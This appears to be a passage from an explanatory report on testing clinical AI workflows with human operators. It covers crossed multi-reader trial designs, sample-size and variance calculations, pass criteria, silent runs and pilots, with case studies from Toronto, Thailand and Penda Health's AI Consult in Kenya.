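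A trial needs more cases that the AI handles badly than ordinary work would supply. If the AI does badly on 5% of patients, a random set of 40 photographs will contain about two such cases, too few to show how nurses deal with them. The clinic can include 15 on purpose, then weight them at 5% when it calculates the overall result. Mediocre cases are also worth including because they show where the harm begins. For the radiologists that Yu and colleagues tested, the AI went from helpful to harmful once its probability was more than 20 points off, and a trial with only excellent and terrible predictions would have missed this.

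The cases an AI handles badly usually come from different patients than the ones it handles well, so a drop in accuracy might be due to the patients instead of the AI. Results on the same cases without the AI help to separate these two causes. The clinic could also show some nurses a photograph with the right score and others the same photograph with a wrong score. An invented score may look implausible next to the image, so a real error would be better, such as the score the AI gives to a dimmer copy.

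### How far can 450 students and 10 patients be trusted?

Most participants in the nurse experiment were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show reliably how working nurses respond. Experienced staff may resist misleading predictions better, as the most experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, so the drop of around 100% could be too high an estimate for a real ward. The direction of the effect is easier to believe because it also appeared among Hou and colleagues' specialists. One advantage of using students was that they enrolled through a course activity, which probably brought in fewer AI enthusiasts than an open invitation would have.

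The small number of patients is a bigger limitation. The experiment produced more than 4,000 judgements, but they all concern the same 10 patients, and the results at the extremes must depend on even fewer. If one of the patients with a misleading prediction happened to be unusually confusing, testing hundreds more students would only give a more precise measure of how confusing that patient was.

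### Varying several things at once

Testing one change at a time can miss the combinations that a hazard analysis warns about. Suppose nurses miss 4% of referrals when the waiting room is quiet and the photographs are clear. Dim photographs alone raise this to 6%, and so does a full waiting room alone. If the two effects added up, nurses would miss 8% under both conditions. But if rushed nurses stop looking closely at photographs, the figure could be 20%, and the clinic will find this out only if some nurses in the trial see dim photographs while they are rushed. Adding a third factor, whether scores are clear or borderline, gives eight combinations, which is still manageable. Ten such factors would give 1,024, so the clinic has to use its hazard analysis to choose which combinations to test.

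A trial that starts from finished photographs misses the variation between technicians. Studies of observer disagreement in medical imaging often have this gap. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* reviewed 79 such studies and found that 67 had observers interpret the same fixed images, while only 11 repeated both the imaging and the interpretation. The clinic could ask several technicians to photograph the same volunteers, then pass all the photographs through the AI to the nurses.

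The trial's records should state who saw the AI's output and when. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, found this information in only 20 of the 86 papers on human-AI teams that they read in full. Some technicians who can see the score, for example, may retake a photograph when the score surprises them, and the trial would then be testing a different workflow.

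*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent with a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated it. A clinic testing such an agent would have to reset its memory before each nurse's session, or the last nurse would be working with a different AI from the first. If the agent will keep its memory in ordinary use, the clinic would also need to run some sessions after that memory has built up.

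### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every operator judges every case both with and without the AI. Medical imaging researchers call this a multi-reader multi-case study. The US Food and Drug Administration often recommends such studies for new technology, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*.

Crossing, where each person works both with and without the AI, keeps differences between people from being mistaken for effects of the AI. Suppose nurse A is right 90% of the time without the AI and nurse B 70%, and the AI raises each nurse's accuracy by 5 points. If A works without the AI and B works with it, the comparison is 90% against 75%, and the AI appears to do harm. If both nurses work both ways, comparing each nurse's accuracy with and without the AI shows the 5-point gain.

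Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, calculated how much work is saved by a crossed study, in which every radiologist reads every case under both conditions. Their example was an earlier study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta using two kinds of MRI display. Performance was the chance that a radiologist rates a random patient with a tear higher than a random patient without one. The new study had to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between the displays. A crossed study needs eight radiologists and 134 cases to do this, which makes 2,144 readings. A study with a separate group of radiologists for each display needs 20 radiologists and 2,700 readings.

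The order in which people work with and without the AI matters because they may remember a case or improve with practice. Hou and colleagues had everyone answer without the AI first and then review the same patients with it one to two weeks later, so some of the improvement could come from a second look. A second look probably doesn't explain the whole result, because clinicians changed only 5.1% of their correct answers when the AI agreed with them, but switched to the AI's answer 23.5% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Hou and colleagues still call for a new trial in which some clinicians review their answers without AI.

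The eye clinic could avoid the problem by dividing its nurses into two groups and its photographs into two sets. In the first session, one group sees the first set with scores and the second set without, and the other group does the opposite. A few weeks later, the groups switch, so that practice affects both conditions equally.

Full crossing becomes tiring when there are many cases. Hou and colleagues gave each clinician a random 25 of 195 patients, so four clinicians judged a typical patient. This covers many more patients for the same effort, and each clinician still judges the same patients both ways.

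### Four sources of variation

The benefit of the AI for one nurse on one patient is the nurse's error without the AI minus the error with it. In a crossed trial, the clinic can split the differences between these benefits into four parts:

- **Operator.** Some nurses gain more from the AI than others, averaged over all patients.
- **Case.** The AI helps with some patients more than others, averaged over all nurses.
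- **Interaction.** One nurse gains on patients where a colleague does not, beyond what the first two parts explain.
- **Repeat.** The same nurse gets a different benefit on the same patient on another day.

Operator, interaction and repeat variation correspond to level, pattern and occasion noise, but they describe variation in the AI's effect rather than in the decisions themselves. The clinic should respond to each differently. If most of the variation is between nurses, it should look at training or at who uses the AI. If most is between patients, it should find out which kinds of patient the AI handles badly.

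The clinic can't separate interaction from repeat variation unless nurses judge some cases twice under the same conditions. In the version Hillis and Schartz describe, each reader judges every case twice, with enough time in between to forget the first reading. *QICOM* (2026), which describes software for comparing image quality, outlines a plan with eight readers, 24 cases and four hidden repeats. It also says a pilot study must come before anyone chooses the final numbers.

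The variance of a single rating is half the average squared difference between repeat ratings of the same patient. Suppose a nurse rates four patients twice, and the two ratings differ by 10, 6, 4 and 8 points. The squared differences average 54, and half of that is 27, so the standard deviation is about 5 points. Four pairs give only a crude estimate, but eight nurses who each rated four patients twice would give 32 pairs, enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about a quarter of its value.

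### How many operators, and how many cases?

For n operators who each judge m cases r times under each condition, the uncertainty of the average benefit is

variance of the average = V(operator)/n + V(case)/m + V(interaction)/(nm) + V(repeat)/(nmr),

where each V is the variance from that source. Its square root is the standard error. More cases shrink the last three terms but leave the first one unchanged. If nurses' benefits have a standard deviation of 8 points and five nurses take part, the first term is 64/5 = 12.8, so the standard error is at least 3.6 points however many cases they see.

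The table adds standard deviations of 10 points for cases, 12 for the interaction and 15 for repeats, with one reading per condition.

| Operators | Cases | Benefits measured | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 3.6 points |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 1.9 points |
| 450 | 10 | 4,500 | 3.2 points |

Ten nurses with 20 cases each are as informative as five nurses with 400 cases each, for a tenth of the work. The last row has roughly the proportions of the nurse experiment. By this calculation, the experiment's thousands of judgements would be less informative about the average benefit than 40 operators with 50 cases, because ten patients are a small sample.

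With five operators, the uncertainty is even larger than the standard error suggests, because five people give only a rough idea of how much nurses differ. A 95% interval for the average benefit would extend about 10 points either way, so a trial of this size could easily miss a harmful effect of 5 points.

In the MRI example, the number of cases needed rises steeply as the number of readers falls. Six radiologists need 170 cases and five need 213. With three, even 2,000 cases are not enough. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, if the conclusions are to apply to readers who did not take part. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites this advice for a trial in Singapore with 17 radiologists and 500 cases. The 79 imaging studies in the review were typically much smaller, with a median of four observers and 47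 patients, and only ten justified their sample size.

Hillis and Schartz treat the readers as fixed when the results need to apply only to the people in the trial. This removes the uncertainty about other readers, so a trial with five radiologists needs 126 cases instead of 213. A company that sells an AI to hundreds of clinics can't make this assumption, because most of the nurses who use its product won't be in its trial. A clinic with 30 nurses could test all of them and treat them as fixed, but the result would not cover anyone it hires afterwards.

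Published confidence intervals are often too narrow because the analysis doesn't account for the readers. *Docs are ROCs* (2020) says that when researchers pool sensitivity and specificity separately, they almost always calculate confidence intervals from the number of cases and ignore the number of readers. Hou and colleagues accounted for both. Of their 800 pairs of answers, 99 changed from wrong to right between the two rounds and 43 changed from right to wrong, a gain of 7 percentage points. If all the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for that gain would be about 4.1 to 9.9 points. The interval they reported is 1.7 to 13.5, twice as wide, so the 800 pairs gave about as much precision as 190 independent pairs would.

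### Finding the nurse who responds badly

A trial that measures the average well can still miss a minority of operators for whom the AI is harmful. Suppose one nurse in ten responds badly, for example by following every score without looking at the photograph. The chance that a random group of n nurses includes at least one such nurse is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 41% for five nurses and 83% for 17, the number of readers in the Singapore trial. A trial would need 29 nurses to reach 95%.

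The calculation assumes a very large pool of nurses. If the clinic has exactly 30 and three of them respond badly, testing 19 chosen at random would be enough. The clinic might as well test all 30, since that would also show which three need help.

A clinic that includes such a nurse in the trial must also distinguish them from colleagues who had bad luck. With the standard deviations used in the table, an estimate of one nurse's benefit over 20 cases has a standard error of about 4.3 points from interaction and repeats alone. Even if all 29 nurses gained the same from the AI, the unluckiest would appear to gain about 9 points less than average. The clinic should retest the nurses who appear to gain least on new cases before drawing any conclusion. Using new cases also avoids the false correlation between skill and benefit that Yu and colleagues identified.

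### What a trial with no failures can show

A trial may end without a serious error, such as a nurse sending home a patient who urgently needs treatment. If each case independently has a probability p of such an error, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 error-free cases, so most organisations will have to look for very rare errors in a silent run or a pilot.

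Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a study. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a reader should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. A missed case of disease can be counted as an error only if somebody knows the true diagnosis, so a trial on patients without confirmed diagnoses could report no misses simply because nobody could detect one.

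The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, with n as the number of people in the subgroup. If 30 of the 300 patients have cataracts, the trial shows only that the error rate for patients with cataracts is below about 10%. The same reasoning applies to the AI's mistakes. If the AI was wrong on 15 of the 300 patients and the nurses caught every mistake, they could still be missing up to 18% of them. (The exact formula gives 18% for 15 cases, whereas 3/n gives 20%, because the rule is only accurate for samples of more than about 30.)

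Repeated cases from one operator weaken the result because they are not independent. A careful nurse who avoids an error on the first patient will probably avoid it on the next 29 as well. If each operator judges m cases and two decisions by the same operator have a correlation of ρ, a common approximation for the effective number of independent cases is

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose ten nurses each judge 30 cases without a serious error, and the correlation between cases judged by the same nurse is 0.1. The 300 cases then give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate rises from 1% to 3.9%. In the extreme case where some nurses always make the error and others never do, only the number of nurses matters, so ten nurses without an error would show only that fewer than 26% of all nurses always make it.

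### Setting the pass criteria

The clinic needs to choose its measures and metrics, along with the cases and the analysis, before the trial starts. If it chooses its criteria after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose ones that the workflow meets. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research for the US Air Force, distinguishes a measure, such as the share of correct decisions, from a metric, the level that counts as good enough.

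The main criteria should apply to the final result. For the eye clinic, this is the referral decision, judged against the confirmed diagnosis. The table lists possible criteria, all comparing work with the AI to work without it.

| What to check | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| Average | The 95% interval for the change in correct referrals stays above −3 points |
| Spread | Nurses' error rates vary no more than they do without the AI |
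| Shared errors | Two nurses are both wrong about no more patients than before |
| Cases where the AI is poor | Accuracy falls by no more than 10 points |
| Worst patient group | The share of disease that nurses find falls by no more than 5 points |
| Time | As many patients get a decision before going home |

The first criterion uses an interval because a small trial can produce a good average by luck. Suppose the measured gain is 1 point. With five nurses and 400 cases, the interval runs from about −9 to +11 points, so the trial can't rule out serious harm and the workflow does not pass. With 40 nurses and 50 cases, it runs from about −2.9 to +4.9, and the workflow just passes. Hillis and Schartz call the lowest acceptable change a noninferiority margin. If a clinic instead approved any AI with "no significant difference", a smaller trial would make approval more likely, because small trials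 rarely find significant differences.

The trial should use the criteria on spread and shared errors together, because nurses who all copy the AI would easily meet the spread criterion while making the same mistakes.

The voice trial shows that criteria for the average and for the worst cases can lead to different verdicts. Its 7-point gain would pass almost any criterion for the average. Clinicians' sensitivity to precancerous or malignant growths also rose from 53.9% to 75.0%, while specificity fell slightly from 90.6% to 88.1%. But the 8.7-point loss when the AI was wrong would exceed a 5-point limit. The right limit depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do at that step. Here a clinician still has to examine the larynx, so a wrong first impression may do little harm if it doesn't delay the examination. The same loss at the last step before treatment would be much more serious.

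A criterion for the worst group works only if the group is large enough. The rise in sensitivity in the voice trial is based on 34 patients, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 42 points. Adding groups also increases the chance of failing one by luck. If a trial checks ten groups whose results are independent, and each has a 5% chance of failing by luck, a good workflow will fail at least one criterion about 40% of the time. The clinic should pick a few groups that its hazard analysis gives it reason to worry about, such as patients with cataracts.

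The trial should also include everything the operators will see. Hou and colleagues' system produced a separate alert for suspected cancer, which flagged about 86% of precancerous or malignant growths when they tested the AI alone. They left the alert out of the trial with clinicians, so nobody yet knows whether it would improve clinicians' decisions.

Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that patching a workflow after it fails can introduce new weaknesses, and that every trial misses some weaknesses. They recommend using trials to help operators recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted. The National Academies report suggests measuring how long people take to recover when the AI reaches its limits. Recovery time would also be a useful pass criterion. After any fix, the clinic needs to test the workflow on new cases, because success on the old ones may only show that the developers corrected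 those particular errors.

### Is testing with people too expensive?

Morey, Rayo and Woods acknowledge that Joint Activity Testing is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an AI alone, and that it takes expertise to plan. An AI company that tests several versions of a model in a week can't recruit 30 nurses for each.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose three tiers of evaluation. In the first, developers test the AI alone, which is fast and cheap. In the second, they test it with stand-ins for people, such as AI models trained to behave like users. They test with real participants only in the third, when a system is close to deployment or researchers need a baseline for a new field. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest shared testing platforms to spread the cost.

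The second tier is the least certain. Kulveit and colleagues say that current simulated users probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion, mental biases and the diversity of real people, so they recommend using them only for early screening. The Oxford trial supports that caution, because its simulated patients failed to show where real people would struggle. Data from real operators may be a better stand-in, as they were for Agarwal and colleagues, but an organisation would need to run at least one trial with people to collect them.

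Kulveit and colleagues also discuss the objection that people vary so much that results are noisy and hard to reproduce. They reply that good experimental design can account for the variation. A clinic also needs to know about much of this variation, because its patients will meet different nurses on different days. A simulated user that behaves the same way every time would give a cleaner result but hide that variation.

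The proposal is a position paper and includes no measurements of the resources each tier needs or how many problems it finds. A trial in a single organisation may be less work than it sounds. If all 30 nurses at the clinic judge 50 photographs with and without the AI, at three minutes per judgement, the trial takes 150 hours, or five hours per nurse. Finding 50 suitable photographs with confirmed diagnoses, including enough that the AI gets wrong, may well take longer. Testing the technicians' step takes more work still, because somebody has to sit for the photographs.

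Leaving real participants until the last tier also makes serious problems expensive to fix, because by then the developers have finished the display and the clinic may have signed a contract. For this reason, Morey, Rayo and Woods want joint tests to happen earlier, and they are building software to make them quicker. The National Academies report goes further and calls for tests with users before every software update, particularly when the update changes what users see or how the system behaves.

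Small early trials are a reasonable compromise because rejecting a workflow takes far fewer participants than approving one. Most earlier projects by Morey, Rayo and Woods's laboratory had only 20 to 30 participants, and the researchers report that every Joint Activity Test they have run revealed significant weaknesses. If a misleading score lowers nearly every nurse's accuracy by 40 points, the clinic will notice in a single afternoon with five nurses and a dozen badly scored photographs. It can then ask for a different display before paying for the full trial. If the five nurses cope well, the clinic has learned much less, since there is a 59% chance that the group included none of the one in ten nurses who would respond badly.

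## What does early live use reveal that a simulated trial misses?

In a whole-workflow trial, nurses judge prepared photographs with no patients waiting and few other people using the software. In a working clinic, the connection may be slow, the technician may be in a hurry, and the patient may have left by the time the AI's score appears. An organisation can look for problems like these in stages, starting with a stage that doesn't affect any patient.

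### Silent run, pilot and wider use

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the AI processes live cases but the decision-makers don't see its output. A pilot then shows the output to a limited group of operators, with close measurement and the option to stop. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that during a pilot a person approve the AI's actions, the AI have limited permissions, and staff have a tested way of working without it.

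| Stage | Who sees the output | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-workflow trial | Operators, on prepared cases | How people respond to good and bad output | Heavy load, interruptions, real patients |
| Silent run | Evaluators only | Accuracy on local cases, number of alerts, rejected inputs, response times | How people respond |
| Pilot | A limited group of operators | Overrides, workarounds, rework, delay | Rare failures, less willing staff |
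| Wider use | All operators | Rarer failures, differences between many sites | What would have happened without the AI |

A silent run at a children's hospital in Toronto found a fault that prepared cases would have hidden. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. On the original images, the model had a 0.90 chance of scoring a random kidney that needed surgery above a random one that didn't. On 150 new patients, that chance was 0.50, no better than a coin toss, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

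The researchers first suspected a change in the patients, because the new ones were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets, and it scored 0.91 on another 202 patients. A trial with prepared cases from the original collection would have used only JPEGs, so it would not have revealed the file format problem.

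A silent run can't show how people will react to the output. According to Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, a silent run can establish local accuracy and the likely number of alerts, but not whether the workflow will improve results once people act on the alerts.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Google's test of an AI for diabetic eye disease in Thailand is an early example of using such a system in ordinary working conditions. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The workflow closely resembled the hypothetical eye clinic's, except that the nurses took the photographs themselves. Before the AI was introduced, they emailed a specialist the photographs that looked normal, in batches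 covering several weeks, and typically waited another week or two for the results. An AI that gave results while the patient was still there could save a lot of time.

The AI rejected photographs below a certain quality because its developers had trained it on good ones and wanted its results to be accurate. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that the AI rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing the photographs.

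The connection caused further delays because each image had to go to a remote server. According to MIT Technology Review, one nurse complained that the clinic had screened only 10 people in two hours, although patients had been there since six in the morning.

A strict quality check can make the AI look better in its own test while fewer patients get an answer. Suppose an AI accepts 80% of photographs and reads 95% of those correctly. It then gives a right answer for 76% of all photographs, a wrong one for 4% and none for 20%. With a looser check, it might accept 95% and read 90% of those correctly, which gives 85.5% right, 9.5% wrong and 5% with no answer. The better setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with an unnecessary trip for a patient whose photograph was rejected, and a test of the AI's accuracy doesn't count those trips.

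The share of patients affected by rejected photographs can also be larger than the share of photographs rejected. If a clinic photographs both eyes and refers the patient when the AI rejects either image, a 20% rejection rate affects 36% of patients when the rejections are independent. If bad light or a cataract tends to spoil both images, the figure is closer to 20%.

In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) reports that the team responded by asking eye specialists to review rejected images together with the patients' medical records, instead of automatically referring everyone with a rejected image. This spared some patients a needless trip without any change to the AI. Beede also reports that nurses could identify a positive result immediately, which led to quicker referrals.

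A silent run could have counted the rejected images and timed the uploads, but it would not have shown nurses editing photographs or patients deciding whether to miss a day's work. It also would not have revealed that several nurses hoped to use the AI's results to convince doctors who dismissed the nurses' own readings, as they told Beede and colleagues.

An AI can be highly accurate and still run into these difficulties. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* covered 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The AI was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease, and 31.5% of patients were referred because they had disease or poor vision or because the AI could not grade their images.

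### The first weeks of AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of the tool's introduction. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

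An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Reviewers found no harmful advice in 100 cases, but officers used this version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore made the new version run automatically, and staff tested it extensively before any officer used it with patients. They found, for example, that acknowledging one red alert could set off another check and start a cycle of alerts. They also found that checking the plan only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory was too late, because the officer had often already explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

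Penda randomly gave half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool on 30 January 2025. Staff who watched officers at work soon found that so many were using the tool at once that its answers arrived too late to be useful. Earlier tests had not revealed this delay. Engineers rewrote parts of the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. A silent run at full volume might have revealed the delay, but only if somebody had recorded response times, since nobody would have been waiting for the answers.

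Some officers also routinely wrote their notes after the visit, which made the tool less useful because the patient might already have collected the medicine when the AI checked the prescription. Penda coached these officers to write their notes during the visit. It also revised the model's instructions after officers complained about requests for tests their clinics did not have.

To see whether officers acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits in which at least one part was still red at its last AI check. For the other half of the officers, the tool ran in shadow mode, with its alerts hidden, so Penda could calculate the same figure for them. At first it was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts were leaving almost as many problems unresolved as those who could not.

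From March, respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and officers received their own figures and rank among their peers. The unresolved share fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other. Independent doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among officers with the tool than among those without it in the same period, with 95% confidence intervals.

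| Type of error | First month | From March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Based on the study's other figures, the treatment error rate from March onward was about 57% of visits for officers without the tool and about 49% for those with it. The diagnostic error rates were about 35% and 29%.

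A pilot that ended after a month would have found no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment. It's less certain that coaching made the difference, because the software had also become faster, the alerts had improved and officers had gained more practice. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, so part of the improvement in diagnosis and treatment may be chance.

The doctors judged written records, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The doctors often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) avoided relying on notes alone. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after seeing a language model's comments. Doctors who had examined and treated the same patients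 then compared the two plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

Penda's officers also differed in ways the average didn't show. The tenth of officers who left the fewest alerts unresolved went from leaving some in about 20% of visits to leaving none. Those who left the most unresolved improved at first but slipped back towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these officers had stopped paying attention to the tool.

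### An alert that nobody sees

Two patients whose cases led to safety reports at Penda died. One was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The tool, running silently, raised several red alerts about the patient's heart and lungs, but the officer did not have access to it. The other was an infant with low oxygen, whose officer had access. The tool recommended oxygen, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably. Penda was not yet recording whether officers acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the officer saw the advice.

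Penda's reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if officers had seen and followed the alerts. These cases show that although a silent run leaves care unchanged, it can keep staff from seeing a warning that might save a patient. Before the run starts, an organisation should decide whether somebody will read the most serious alerts as they arrive and contact staff about a patient in danger. Contacting staff would interfere slightly with the measurement, but most of the data would still be usable.

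### The same tool with less encouragement

Four days after that study ended, a randomised trial of the same tool began at Penda's 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 officers who had the tool with 51 who did not. The trial added no incentives for using it. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial showed no clear effect.

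Experts also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in 28.4% of cases. A silent run could have produced the 92% figure and made the tool look ready, but only live use could show how often officers would not fully follow good advice.

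The officers' written diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. Better plans may not have prevented many treatment failures because failures were already rare and often depend on what happens outside the clinic.

Visits took longer with the tool in the first study but not in the later trial. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. If staff had been busy 75% of the time before, a proportional increase of that size in the average visit would have kept them busy about 95% of the time. Patients would then have waited more than seven times as long, according to a standard queueing formula. In the later trial, the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Officers may have become faster with practice or spent less time on the advice, or the two studies may have measured time differently.

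### Live use outside medicine

Generative AI in offices can add work that a test of the AI would not reveal. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, summarise a recent workplace field study in which employees juggled several AI-assisted tasks at once, took on a wider range of work, and found their days more intense and fragmented. An organisation that counted only the minutes saved on each task would have missed this, because employees filled the saved time with other work.

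Schwartz and Waters use the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work around an AI. They argue that most evaluations treat this variety as a nuisance to remove, although it can decide whether a new system succeeds. Their proposed Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) would measure it on a large scale. Panels of remote participants would use commercial AI systems on realistic tasks and describe how they used, repurposed or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" would turn the results into indicators that organisations could compare.

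With FRAME, an organisation could observe more kinds of user than it could recruit by itself. But the panels would work on substitute tasks in a controlled setting, so this part of the proposal is closer to a very large simulated trial than to a pilot. It would probably not have revealed Penda's overloaded software or the habit of writing notes after the patient had left. FRAME is still a proposal and has no results to compare with those of ordinary pilots.

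### What to record from the first day

Every record should show which version of the AI was running, who was using it and where, and whether its output appeared on the screen. Without the last item, investigators can't tell whether an operator ignored an alert or was never shown it, as the death of the infant in Nairobi shows.

The eye clinic should count every photograph the AI rejects, including those a technician later replaces with a better one. If it counts only the final photographs, the rejection rate will look low even if technicians retook many of them.

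The clinic should log the AI's score, the nurse's decision and, where possible, the nurse's reason. The number of times nurses override the AI doesn't show who was right. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when staff seldom change an AI's drafts, either the drafts are good or the staff aren't reading them carefully. They cite a study in which an AI and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and the humans were wrong in nearly half of the disagreements. A specialist should therefore review a random sample of agreements as well as disagreements, because when the nurse and the AI make the same mistake, there is no override to review.

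Measuring rework and delay over the patient's whole visit is important because an AI can move work from one step to another. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a trial in which an AI interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The consultation took 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. But patients had already spent an average of 3.5 minutes with the AI, and the specialist also had to read its report, so the trial did not show that anyone saved time overall.

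**Sites and operators.** Suppose ten clinics each take the same number of photographs, and the AI rejects 4% at nine of them and 40% at the tenth. The overall rejection rate is 7.6%, which may look acceptable. The tenth clinic may just need better lighting, but nobody will see the problem unless the results are broken down by clinic.

Measured accuracy can also change when the AI has not. Suppose a hospital AI flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. In a silent run, 40% of its alerts are right. In a pilot, nurses act on the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 cases, so only 20% of the alerts seem right, although the AI is just as accurate as before and patients are better off. To tell this apart from a real drop in accuracy, the hospital needs a comparison group without the alerts, as Penda had.

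### Rules for pausing

Staff who have worked for months to introduce an AI may find it hard to stop using it, and they can usually find an explanation for a bad week. Limits are easier to agree on before the pilot, when nobody knows the results. Poursoltan and colleagues list possible responses to poor results, including changing a threshold, narrowing the AI's use, suspending it and withdrawing it, but they give no numerical limits, so each organisation has to choose its own. The table suggests some for the eye clinic, assuming the clinic expects from its silent run that the AI will reject 5% of photographs.

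| What happens | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| The AI rejects 10 or more of 100 photographs at one site | Inspect the camera and room the same day |
| The same happens in the next 100 photographs | Pause at that site |
| Scores take over a minute for half an hour | Work without the AI for the rest of the day |
| An alert fails to appear on the screen | Pause everywhere until engineers find the cause |
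| A nurse overrides none, or more than half, of 50 alerts | A specialist reviews that nurse's cases |
| Staff time per patient, including retakes, is above its old level for two weeks | Stop adding new sites |
| The AI may have contributed to serious harm | Pause everywhere and investigate |

The clinic can calculate how often a limit like the first one will cause a false alarm. If the true rejection rate is 5%, the AI will reject 10 or more of 100 photographs about 3% of the time by chance. If the rate is 20%, close to the Thai figure, it will reject that many more than 99% of the time, so a hundred photographs are enough to detect a problem of that size.

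Repeated checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm, to about 25% over ten batches of 100. If the clinic paused each time, staff might soon lose patience with the rule. Requiring two bad batches in a row before a pause reduces the chance of a needless pause to under 1%, but delays the response to a real problem by one batch. An alert that fails to appear calls for an immediate pause because the next missed alert might concern a patient in danger.

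A pause is safe only if staff can still do the work without the AI, so the clinic should practise working without it before the pilot. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to pause the AI without asking a manager. The clinic should also agree on what has to happen before the AI restarts, such as finding the cause and testing the correction on new cases. Otherwise staff may turn the AI back on just because the queue has grown.

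Pauses and corrections are also useful evidence. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, a configuration error gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool, which affected 45 patient visits. Staff found and corrected the error promptly. If they hadn't, the two groups would have become more alike, making the tool's effect look smaller.

### What guidance asks for

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first live evaluations of AI that helps clinicians make decisions. According to the nursing review, the guideline emphasises clinical performance, safety, how people interact with the system and the setting in which they use it. A pilot that followed it would have to report many of the kinds of problems that occurred in Thailand and Kenya. But because the guideline only covers reporting, it doesn't set limits on rejected photographs or missed alerts.

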